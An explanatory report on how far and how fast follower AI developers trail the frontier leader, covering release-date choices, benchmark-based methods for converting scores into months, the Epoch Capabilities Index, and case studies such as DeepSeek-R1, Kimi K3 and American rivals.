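# How quickly others follow a leading AI developer

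## What does it mean to follow a leading AI developer?

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. The leader is the developer whose model is at the frontier. A follower is any developer that reaches the same level later, and the time between the two is the lag. A leader can become a follower within months, and a company can lead in mathematics while following in programming.

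The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further until it can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Anyone with the final weights and enough computers can run the model.

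### How a developer makes a frontier model

Training a model requires computing power (compute), data, and algorithms, the methods by which training adjusts the parameters. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, pretrained a base model with 671 billion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words).

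A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add a second stage, post-training. They show the model good answers to imitate, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek post-trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, giving it no examples of reasoning to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked the final answers against the correct ones or ran the model's code against a set of tests. Training then adjusted the parameters to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's success rate on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

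Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, describes its own practice much more briefly, but the stages come in the same order. Its *System Card* (2026) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview lists web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as the training data, and describes "substantial post-training" after pretraining. This outline is common knowledge in the industry, but companies guard the details, above all the exact mix of data.

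### Why a second developer can repeat the result

No company has exclusive control over the materials and knowledge needed to build a leading AI model. Several firms can buy chips in quantity, much of the training text is on the open web, and researchers publish, talk and change employers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes three ways a developer with less compute can try to keep up. The developer can find better algorithms and data of its own, work out what the leader did and copy it, or train on text generated by the leader's model, which people in the field loosely call distillation.

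After one laboratory has a breakthrough, knowing that it is possible helps others a good deal, because they can work on the same idea without fearing that it leads nowhere. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

Something similar happened after OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before they answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, included graphs showing that accuracy climbed steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Several other laboratories still had reasoning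 models within months.

Limited compute is the main thing that slows followers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Even a follower that fully understood a new method on the day of its release would still need a training run of, say, three months, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. Most followers also have to use compute on experiments to find out what works. Copying therefore reduces the time a follower needs but doesn't eliminate it, so a lag of zero would be surprising unless the follower had already been working on the same idea.

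### Open-weight and closed models

A developer can publish a model's trained parameters or keep them private. If the parameters are published, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's own service, if at all.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, refuse some requests and withdraw the model. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview, the early version of o1, from the service that let other companies' software use it. A developer cannot recall weights that strangers have already copied. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own release, which is that outsiders could undo a public model's built-in protections by training it further.

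### Four dates for one capability

"When did developer X reach this level?" has up to four answers.

1. The date on which a model first reached the level inside the company.
2. The date on which the company first offered that model to selected users.
3. The date on which the company first sold it to the public.
4. The date on which anyone could first download it.

Claude Mythos Preview has only the first two. Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. By 7 April, six weeks later, it had offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and announced that it would not make the model generally available. This is an example of withholding, which means building a model and then not releasing it, or releasing it only to selected users.

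The wait between the first date and the third has varied a lot. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts it at about seven months for GPT-4, counting from the end of pretraining, and ten months for o1. They think competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after training and testing them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says instead that each major model still spends months in internal use and testing before release. Both may be right about different models, but outsiders can seldom check because companies rarely announce the first date. Buck and Anders also expect the wait to lengthen again if one company pulls well ahead, since it would have less reason to hurry a product out.

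The third date can depend on where the customer lives. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* analyzes 375 releases by four American companies between June 2018 and May 2026, including models that reached Europe late or never. The fourth date can also come after the third. The Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed the open release of the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

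With four dates for the leader and four for the follower, there are sixteen possible lags between two companies at a single level of capability. Most published figures compare public dates, because those are the dates that anyone can look up. What the public dates conceal is how long each company held its model before selling it:

lag between internal dates = lag between public dates + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

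The public lag is accurate if both companies hold their models for equally long before release, but too short if the leader holds its models longer. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for general capability. They say this probably understates the true gap whenever the closed laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. If a leader held its model for six weeks, as Anthropic held Mythos Preview before offering it to partners, and the follower released at once, a public lag of four months would mean a lag of about five and a half months between the laboratories.

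### A worked example: o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 and released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a fuller version of the experimental model described above, and DeepSeek (2025) reported that its performance was "on par with OpenAI-o1". The company made R1 available on its website, through a paid API and as downloadable weights on the same day.

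To turn this into a lag, pick a score and ask when each company's model first passed it. Take 40% on the 2024 AIME problems. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved roughly a tenth of them. o1-preview solved 44.6% and so crossed the line on 12 September. R1, at 79.8%, crossed it on 20 January. Between the two releases lie 130 days, or about 4.3 months. Other scores give the same answer, though not all of them do:

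| Test | o1-preview | o1 (announced, not yet released) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, problems solved at the first attempt | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, rating in programming contests | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

R1 had not quite caught up with o1-preview on GPQA, the test of science questions. Oddly, R1-Zero scored 75.8% on it, above both. Each company ran its own tests, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the differences on the mathematics and programming tests are too large to explain that way. On those two tests R1 beat even the stronger o1, which OpenAI had in September 2024 but had not yet released.

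The lag between the same two companies also depends on which dates are compared. DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview, an earlier version of R1, on its chat site on 20 November 2024, but had not yet released the weights. DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance" for it on AIME and on MATH, another set of mathematics problems. If that claim holds, the lag from public use of o1-preview to public use of R1-Lite-Preview was 69 days, or 2.3 months, at least on mathematics.

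Moving the start date makes a bigger difference. Buck and Anders count ten months of secrecy because "Q*", the project they treat as the origin of o1, existed by November 2023. The lag from then to the downloadable R1 is about 14 months. This is best read as an upper limit, because the project's existence does not show that any OpenAI model could then have scored 44.6% on AIME, and DeepSeek must have had R1 in some form before publishing it. If only downloadable models count, DeepSeek was first and there is no lag to compute, because OpenAI never published the weights of o1-preview.

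DeepSeek was 2.3, 4.3 or 14 months behind OpenAI in reasoning, depending on which two dates are compared, so a figure is of little use without its dates.

The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of dates. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cybersecurity tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Its lag was therefore four months on the narrow tasks and seven on the longer attacks. Both figures are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, so it has to be forecast.

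### Who the followers are

- Rival frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell closed models. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on AI models, counts four substantive providers in this market.
- Large technology firms, such as Meta and Alibaba, can pay for development out of other businesses, and both have wavered over whether to publish their weights.
- Chinese laboratories, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (the company also known as Zhipu), work under American export controls on advanced chips.
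- Open-weight projects, such as Olmo, publish their models for others to build on, usually with far less compute than the leader has.
- State programmes are efforts that a government funds or directs; Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards general AI.

The groups overlap. DeepSeek is both a Chinese laboratory and an open-weight developer, and a government could take over or subsidise any of the companies on its territory.

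### The two decisions that depend on the lag

The lag matters when a developer is deciding whether to withhold a model. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. For this decision, the lag starts when the leader has the model and ends when an equally capable one reaches the people the leader is keeping it from. For a criminal who doesn't want a company watching, it probably ends on the follower's fourth date. Until then, defenders have time to repair software. People disagree about whether withholding a model achieves anything beyond that delay.

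The other is how far a leader can slow down, or "pace", its development. A company that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety work and still be three months ahead if its followers keep to their old speed. But a follower that depends on copying the leader may slow down with it, while one with its own ideas and plenty of compute may not slow at all.

For pacing, the relevant lag is the time between when the leader and a rival each first use a comparable model internally, since a company can use a new model for its own research long before selling it. The leader has to guess its rivals' dates. If a rival's latest public model is four months behind, the rival may have nothing better, or it may already be using a model internally that matches the leader's.

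## How is the lag measured, and why do the estimates disagree?

Analysts estimate most lags from release dates and test scores. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. To get a lag in months, analysts have to choose the benchmarks and a method for converting two series of scores into a length of time. Either choice can change the estimated lag for the same model by a factor of three or four.

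### Three ways to turn scores into months

Companies release models every few weeks or months, and two models almost never get exactly the same score, so it is hard to say when the frontier was at a follower's level. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.72 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a table that Epoch AI compiled from its data of 1 September 2026. The frontier was at 136.64 after OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and it jumped past R1's score to 142.67 with the full o1, which the table dates to 17 December.

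The threshold clock runs from the day a leading model first reaches a chosen score to the day a follower does. With the threshold at R1's own score of 139.72, the clock starts with o1 and runs for 34 days, or 1.1 months. At 136, it starts with o1-mini and runs for 130 days, or 4.3 months. Both answers are correct, so the estimate depends on which threshold the analyst chooses. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used each follower's own score as the threshold, on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in mid-June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

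Bracketing compares a model with the leader's models just below and just above it, and gives the lag as a range. R1's level of 139.72 falls between those of o1-mini and o1, so the lag is between 1.1 and 4.3 months. A straight line between those two models reaches R1's level around the end of October 2024, which gives a central estimate of 2.7 months. The range is wide when the frontier moves in big jumps and narrow when releases come often.

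Trend lines make the estimate depend much less on individual releases. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the reasoning models that set a record when they came out. The line rises by 14 points a year and passes R1's score of 139.72 in mid-November 2024, which puts R1 2.2 months behind. An analyst can also fit a second line through the follower's models and measure the horizontal distance between the two, so that a single lucky release on either side has little effect.

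In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers the distance between lines because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. But a line smooths over real breaks, so if a follower suddenly leapt forward, a line through its older models would still give roughly the old lag. The bracket is safer for one new model, and lines are better for a trend over several years.

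### Looking backward and looking forward

When applied to a model that already exists, all three methods measure a gap that has already closed, but the figure can describe either the start or the end of that gap. DeepSeek's 4.3 months on AIME can be a backward-looking gap for January 2025, when R1 caught up, or a forward-looking gap for September 2024, when DeepSeek still had 4.3 months to go and nobody could yet have measured it.

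Analysts who want a current figure therefore use the backward-looking gap. If they dated each gap by the leader's release, recent figures would be too short, because a lead that nobody has matched yet has no end date and drops out of the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) gives an example from WeirdML, a benchmark of deliberately odd machine-learning tasks. R1 arrived four months after o1-preview but did not match OpenAI's reasoning models on these tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched them, so analysts could give only a minimum for the lag at that level.

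The forward- and backward-looking gaps are equal if the trend lines of leader and follower rise at the same rate, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the leader's line is steeper. Two people who agree on the trends can therefore quote five months and ten months for the same pair of countries on the same day, because one is measuring the backward-looking gap and the other the forward-looking gap.

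### How the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark can only separate models within a limited range of ability. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive near that difficulty and useless elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely extends the range, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

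Scores published by Epoch AI show that a benchmark can be useful for measuring the lag only for a limited period. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% of a mock AIME, so GSM8K is little use for measuring any lag after GPT-4, and the mock AIME is little use for measuring one before it. By August 2025, GPT-5 was solving 91% of the mock AIME and 27% of FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems.

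The ECI gets round this by joining benchmarks of different difficulty, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has a single number for its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The formula is:

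expected score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it approaches 100% or 0% as capability moves far above or below that level. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability.

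Epoch AI's *Methodology* works through two benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model with an ECI of 150 has a capability 4.6 above that difficulty. Its expected score on ARC-AGI is σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%. On WeirdML it is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
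|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In practice Epoch AI works backwards from the scores, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all of them together. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models have scores on the benchmarks used for each. For the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise of the frontier over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the rest of the scale.

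Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do. They found that Claude models scored above the formula's prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and below it on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A follower that puts most of its effort into programming could match the leader there and trail far behind in other areas, and its ECI would fall somewhere in between.

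Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, in which case the index overrates their models. Scores also change whenever new results come in, because Epoch AI fits all the results together. R1's score was 138.04 in an earlier edition and is now 139.72, so comparing scores from different editions is risky.

### Private benchmarks give a longer lag than public ones

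In May 2026 the researchers who run WeirdML applied the threshold clock to 17 benchmarks, comparing open-weight models with closed ones. On most benchmarks they set a threshold at every five percentage points. When the first open-weight model crossed a threshold, they counted how many months earlier a closed model had crossed it and dated the result to the open-weight model's release. This produced about 110 data points.

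Open-weight models were about 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. In both groups the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made little difference from July 2024 onwards, but before then their gap was notably larger.

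The researchers suspect that developers of open-weight models tailor their training to the public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. They also speculate that the gap in real work is larger than even the private benchmarks indicate, because the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. The first explanation is plausible, but public and private benchmarks differ in other ways. For instance, all three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, so weak reasoning would produce much the same results as training tailored to public tests.

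Several things could have pushed the results up or down.

- Evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models through third-party hosting companies, so that private questions stay private. Faulty hosting sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse than it should. This makes the gap look too long, mostly on private benchmarks.
- Every score involves some luck, and the first model to cross a threshold has probably had good luck. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances of an early crossing. This also makes the gap look too long.
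- No benchmark covers every model. A missing open-weight model makes the gap look too long and a missing closed model makes it look too short. The researchers discarded thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result much. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to let in data that it had excluded.
- Some private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and ARC-AGI's evaluators have to send its puzzles through the companies' own services. If closed models benefited, they crossed thresholds too early and the gap looks too long.
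- Training towards public tests makes the public gap look too short if followers do more of it than leaders.

The averaging method also affects the estimate. A strong new model can cross several thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models passed long ago. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, closed a gap that had lasted about ten months, although overall it was less than ten months behind. The study therefore measures how long gaps last, which tends to be longer than the newest model's lag at its own best score.

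Most of the errors with a known direction lengthen the private figure, so 8–10 months is more likely to be too high than too low for benchmark tasks. But 4–6 months is not a firm lower limit, because first-crosser luck and the averaging inflate that figure as well. The data also vary in quality, since a single independent evaluator ran every model under comparable settings on only six of the 17 benchmarks.

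Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is harder to establish than its size. This study found it growing since early 2025, while yaroslavvb's clock on the Artificial Analysis index shows it shrinking, from 9.8 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The 9.8-month peak comes from DeepSeek V3, which that index scores level with Claude 3 Opus. In Epoch AI's table, the frontier first passed V3's score in September 2024, which makes its lag about 3.5 months. Because the two sources disagree so much about the starting point, the change since then is also uncertain.

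### One model with many lags: Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* still put the gap at perhaps 3–5 months, down from a debated 6–9. Moonshot's own announcement, also titled *Kimi K3*, said the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

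The day after the announcement, scaling01 began estimating the lag in several ways. Epoch AI had not yet published a score, so the analyst calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 from the benchmark results then available. Epoch AI has since published a score of 157.33 in the September table. The last two rows below show the lag calculated the same way from Epoch AI's score.

| Measure | Comparison | Lag in months |
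|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, bracket | K3 against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6, central estimate 1.5 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | Chinese against American frontier | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, bracket | K3 against GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3, central estimate 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | Chinese against American frontier | 6.1 |
| ECI, looking forward | Moonshot's trend to Claude Mythos Preview's level | 8.6 |
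| ECI, looking forward | Chinese frontier trend to Mythos Preview's level | 11.0 |
| Epoch AI's own ECI, bracket | K3 against GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3, central estimate 4.9 |
| Epoch AI's own ECI, frontier trend | K3 against the American frontier line | 5.1 |

Using the official score hardly changes the result. K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), but nearer the middle. The error in the score matters more. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. The lag is 2.8 months if counted from the first American model to reach the top of that range (GPT-5.5 Pro, in April), and 7.1 months if counted from the first to reach the bottom (GPT-5.2 Pro, in December). Both figures treat the American models' scores as exact, although those scores also have error. About five months is a sensible central estimate, towards the short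 end of the 4–14 months Epoch AI has found for Chinese models since 2023.

The choice of index matters more than the choice of method. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model 57 points on the company's index and calls it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability. Moonshot also emphasized those tasks in its announcement, where 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents and none tested cybersecurity or very hard mathematics.

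K3 was further behind on the tasks that Moonshot left out. On FrontierMath it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 on turning software flaws into attacks. K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tests, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. The assessors switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. So K3 was level with the frontier at building web pages, about five months behind in general, and more than seven months behind in hard mathematics.

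The forward-looking figures need more care because they rely on a converted score. Anthropic never had an Epoch score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the index to get about 161. On the frontier trend lines, Chinese models reach 161 in March 2027, with a range from December 2026 to June 2027. Moonshot's own line is steeper and reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, and Z.ai's reaches it about a week later. All these lags count from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. From K3's release, the remaining wait was about 5.3 months on Moonshot's line and 7.7 months on the Chinese frontier line.

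The whole scale has moved, so redoing the forecast with only K3's higher official score would be misleading. That score is less than four points short of 161, but Mythos Preview would presumably score higher now as well, since Fable 5, which scaling01 had at 160, is now at 162.48.

The direction of the trend also depends on the index. scaling01's curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. One possible reason is that the Artificial Analysis index is capped at 100, which narrows the gaps between the leaders' scores near the top. scaling01 tried to correct for this, and the two Chinese laboratories still appeared to be improving faster. They may have trained for the kinds of task the index tests, learned from the leaders' models, or had an unusually productive year.

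### Why a gap of 3 percent is not a number of months

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. The gap had been 15% early in the year and 9% in May. The article also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. The two measures must use different scales, since otherwise the gap would have tripled between March and May.

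The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale has its zero. On Epoch AI's scale, K3 is 5.15 points below Fable 5, which is 3.2% of Fable 5's score. The formula uses only the differences between scores and difficulties, so Epoch AI could subtract 100 from all of them and it would predict the same benchmark results. K3 would then be 8.2% behind. On the present scale, even the GPT-4 of March 2023 is only 22% below Fable 5, which came out 39 months later.

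The share of tasks a model solves does have a natural zero, but converting it to months still depends on the benchmark. By the slopes above, ten percentage points near the middle of the range equal about 1.9 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. At 14 ECI points a year, that is 1.6 months on ARC-AGI and 4.3 on WeirdML.

Elo ratings are even harder to convert into time. They express the odds that one competitor beats another, with a 400-point gap meaning odds of ten to one. On an office-work benchmark that Artificial Analysis rates this way, K3 has 1,543 points and Fable 5 has 1,574, which means Fable 5 would win about 54% of comparisons. Moonshot's previous general model, Kimi K2.6, scored 727 points lower than K3 and came out only 87 days earlier. At Moonshot's pace between those two models, gaining 31 points would take less than four days, which is implausibly short as an estimate of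 K3's lag behind Fable 5.

A gap in points can be converted into months only if someone has measured how fast the frontier rises on that scale. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale and that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months. The conversion is still rough, because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, that would be almost seven months, but Epoch AI directly measured a lag of four months.

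### The lead that release dates conceal

Every lag in the table above starts from a public date. Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the April date that scaling01 used. Starting in February would lengthen each forward-looking gap by 1.4 months, so 8.6 months would become 10.0 and 11.0 would become 12.4. scaling01 kept the April date because the February version may have differed from the final one, and because nobody knows the internal dates of the other companies' models.

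K3's backward-looking gap is the same whichever date one uses, because K3 is well below Mythos Preview's level. This is a general weakness of backward-looking gaps, since a model that a company keeps to itself does not affect the measured lag until a follower reaches its level. If the leaders kept improving internally for a year but released nothing, followers would catch up with the unchanged public frontier and the measured lag would fall towards zero, even if the followers had gained nothing on the models the leaders were using internally.

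scaling01 suspects that something like this lay behind K3's apparent success, with OpenAI and Anthropic holding back their strongest models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear. The analyst also thinks that American companies spend perhaps a month longer on safety testing than Chinese ones do. If so, public dates understate the American lead by about that month, even when nobody is deliberately holding anything back.

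Epoch AI's table is consistent with the suspicion but is weak evidence for it. Fable 5 set a record on 9 June 2026, and no newer model had beaten it in the data of 1 September, twelve weeks later. By then the frontier trend had risen to about 165, roughly two and a half points above Fable 5's score. But a pause of that length isn't unusual. After o1 set its record in December 2024, no public model beat it for fifteen weeks.

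## How quickly do rival frontier companies match a new lead?

A leading AI company's nearest followers are usually its American competitors. Epoch AI finds that American developers built every model that has topped its index since 2023. The five relevant companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models.

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and the median one stayed on top for about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads belonged to o1, at 98 days. (It would be 104 if one dated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which overtook o1, from 31 March 2025 and not from its experimental release six days earlier.)

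It is tempting to conclude that a leader now has seven weeks before a rival catches up. The real figure is somewhat longer.

### How often the lead changes company

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times, and describes this as partly a sign of much fiercer competition. But in about half of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. Between June and October 2025, for example, o3-pro replaced o3, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5.

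By Epoch AI's scores, the lead had changed companies only eight times by mid-June 2026. OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024 and for 216 days from April 2025, while Google's two leads lasted 22 and 23 days. Competition has increased since GPT-4, but OpenAI's leads of six and seven months were much longer than seven weeks.

Even that count is a little uncertain. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 0.3 points higher. OpenAI therefore kept the lead, but by far less than the error in either score. Claude Fable 5 falls 0.3 points short of GPT-5.5 Pro in the scores Epoch AI published with its count, but sets a record in the September edition. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change of lead, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

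GPT-4's long lead is also partly due to missing data. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, but it has no ECI score. If it was better than GPT-4, GPT-4 itself led for less than eight months, although OpenAI still led for 352 days.

For record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.4 Pro, the median wait until another company had a model with at least the same score was 72 days. The shortest wait was 22 days, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to OpenAI's o3, and the longest was 161 days, from o3-pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Ties aside, this lag is at least as long as a model's time at the top, which ends when any company beats it, including its own developer.

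In one case the nearest rival was Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 reached o1-mini's level in January 2025, four weeks before the first American rival, Grok 3.

### When each company reached the same level

The ten-week figure covers only the first rival to catch up. The table shows each company's first model to reach each of three levels that OpenAI set, and its lag behind OpenAI in months. The dates are Epoch AI's release dates for the versions it scored.

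| Company | GPT-4's level (ECI 125.8) | o1's level (ECI 142.7) | GPT-5's level (ECI 150.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | o1, 17 December 2024 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 May 2024 (14.0) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 (3.2) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 (3.4) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 (11.6) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 (5.1) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 (6.0) |
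| xAI | Grok-2, 12 December 2024 (21.0) | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 (6.7) | Grok 4.20, 17 February 2026 (6.4) |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B, 23 July 2024 (16.3) | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 (15.7) | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 (8.0) |

All four followers took about a year or more to match GPT-4 but matched GPT-5 within eight months. Most of this speedup had happened by the time of o1, which all but Meta matched within seven months.

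Some of these lags depend on very small differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, scored 149.6. If it had scored 0.4 points more, Anthropic's lag at GPT-5's level would be 3.6 months instead of 6.0, and Anthropic would have reached that level six days after Google. Two dates in the GPT-4 column may also be too late, because Epoch AI has scores only for later versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google first showed in February 2024, and Grok-2, which xAI first released that August.

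By mid-June 2026, Google had gone from being the closest follower to being at least four months behind the frontier, counting only models with a score. OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, while Google's scored 155.1, Meta's 154.6 and xAI's 154.3. The frontier had passed all three of the lower scores by 5 February.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still close in the autumn. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task. On 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the next versions, which share one underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. Anthropic probably had the strongest model on sale that week, though its own announcement is weak evidence for a ranking.

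### How a newcomer catches up: xAI

When Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the company had no model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 or was about to. Grok 3, which xAI announced in February 2025, scored 139.1, a score that o1 had passed two months earlier. Grok 4 matched o3's score in July, twelve weeks after OpenAI released o3. xAI had therefore come within about three months of the frontier in roughly two years.

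xAI used an enormous amount of compute to do it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, nearly 12 times as many as Grok-2. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, then the training run needs 100,000 chips for about 100 days. Few companies can pay for that, and a company that can must also find the electricity and get the chips to work together.

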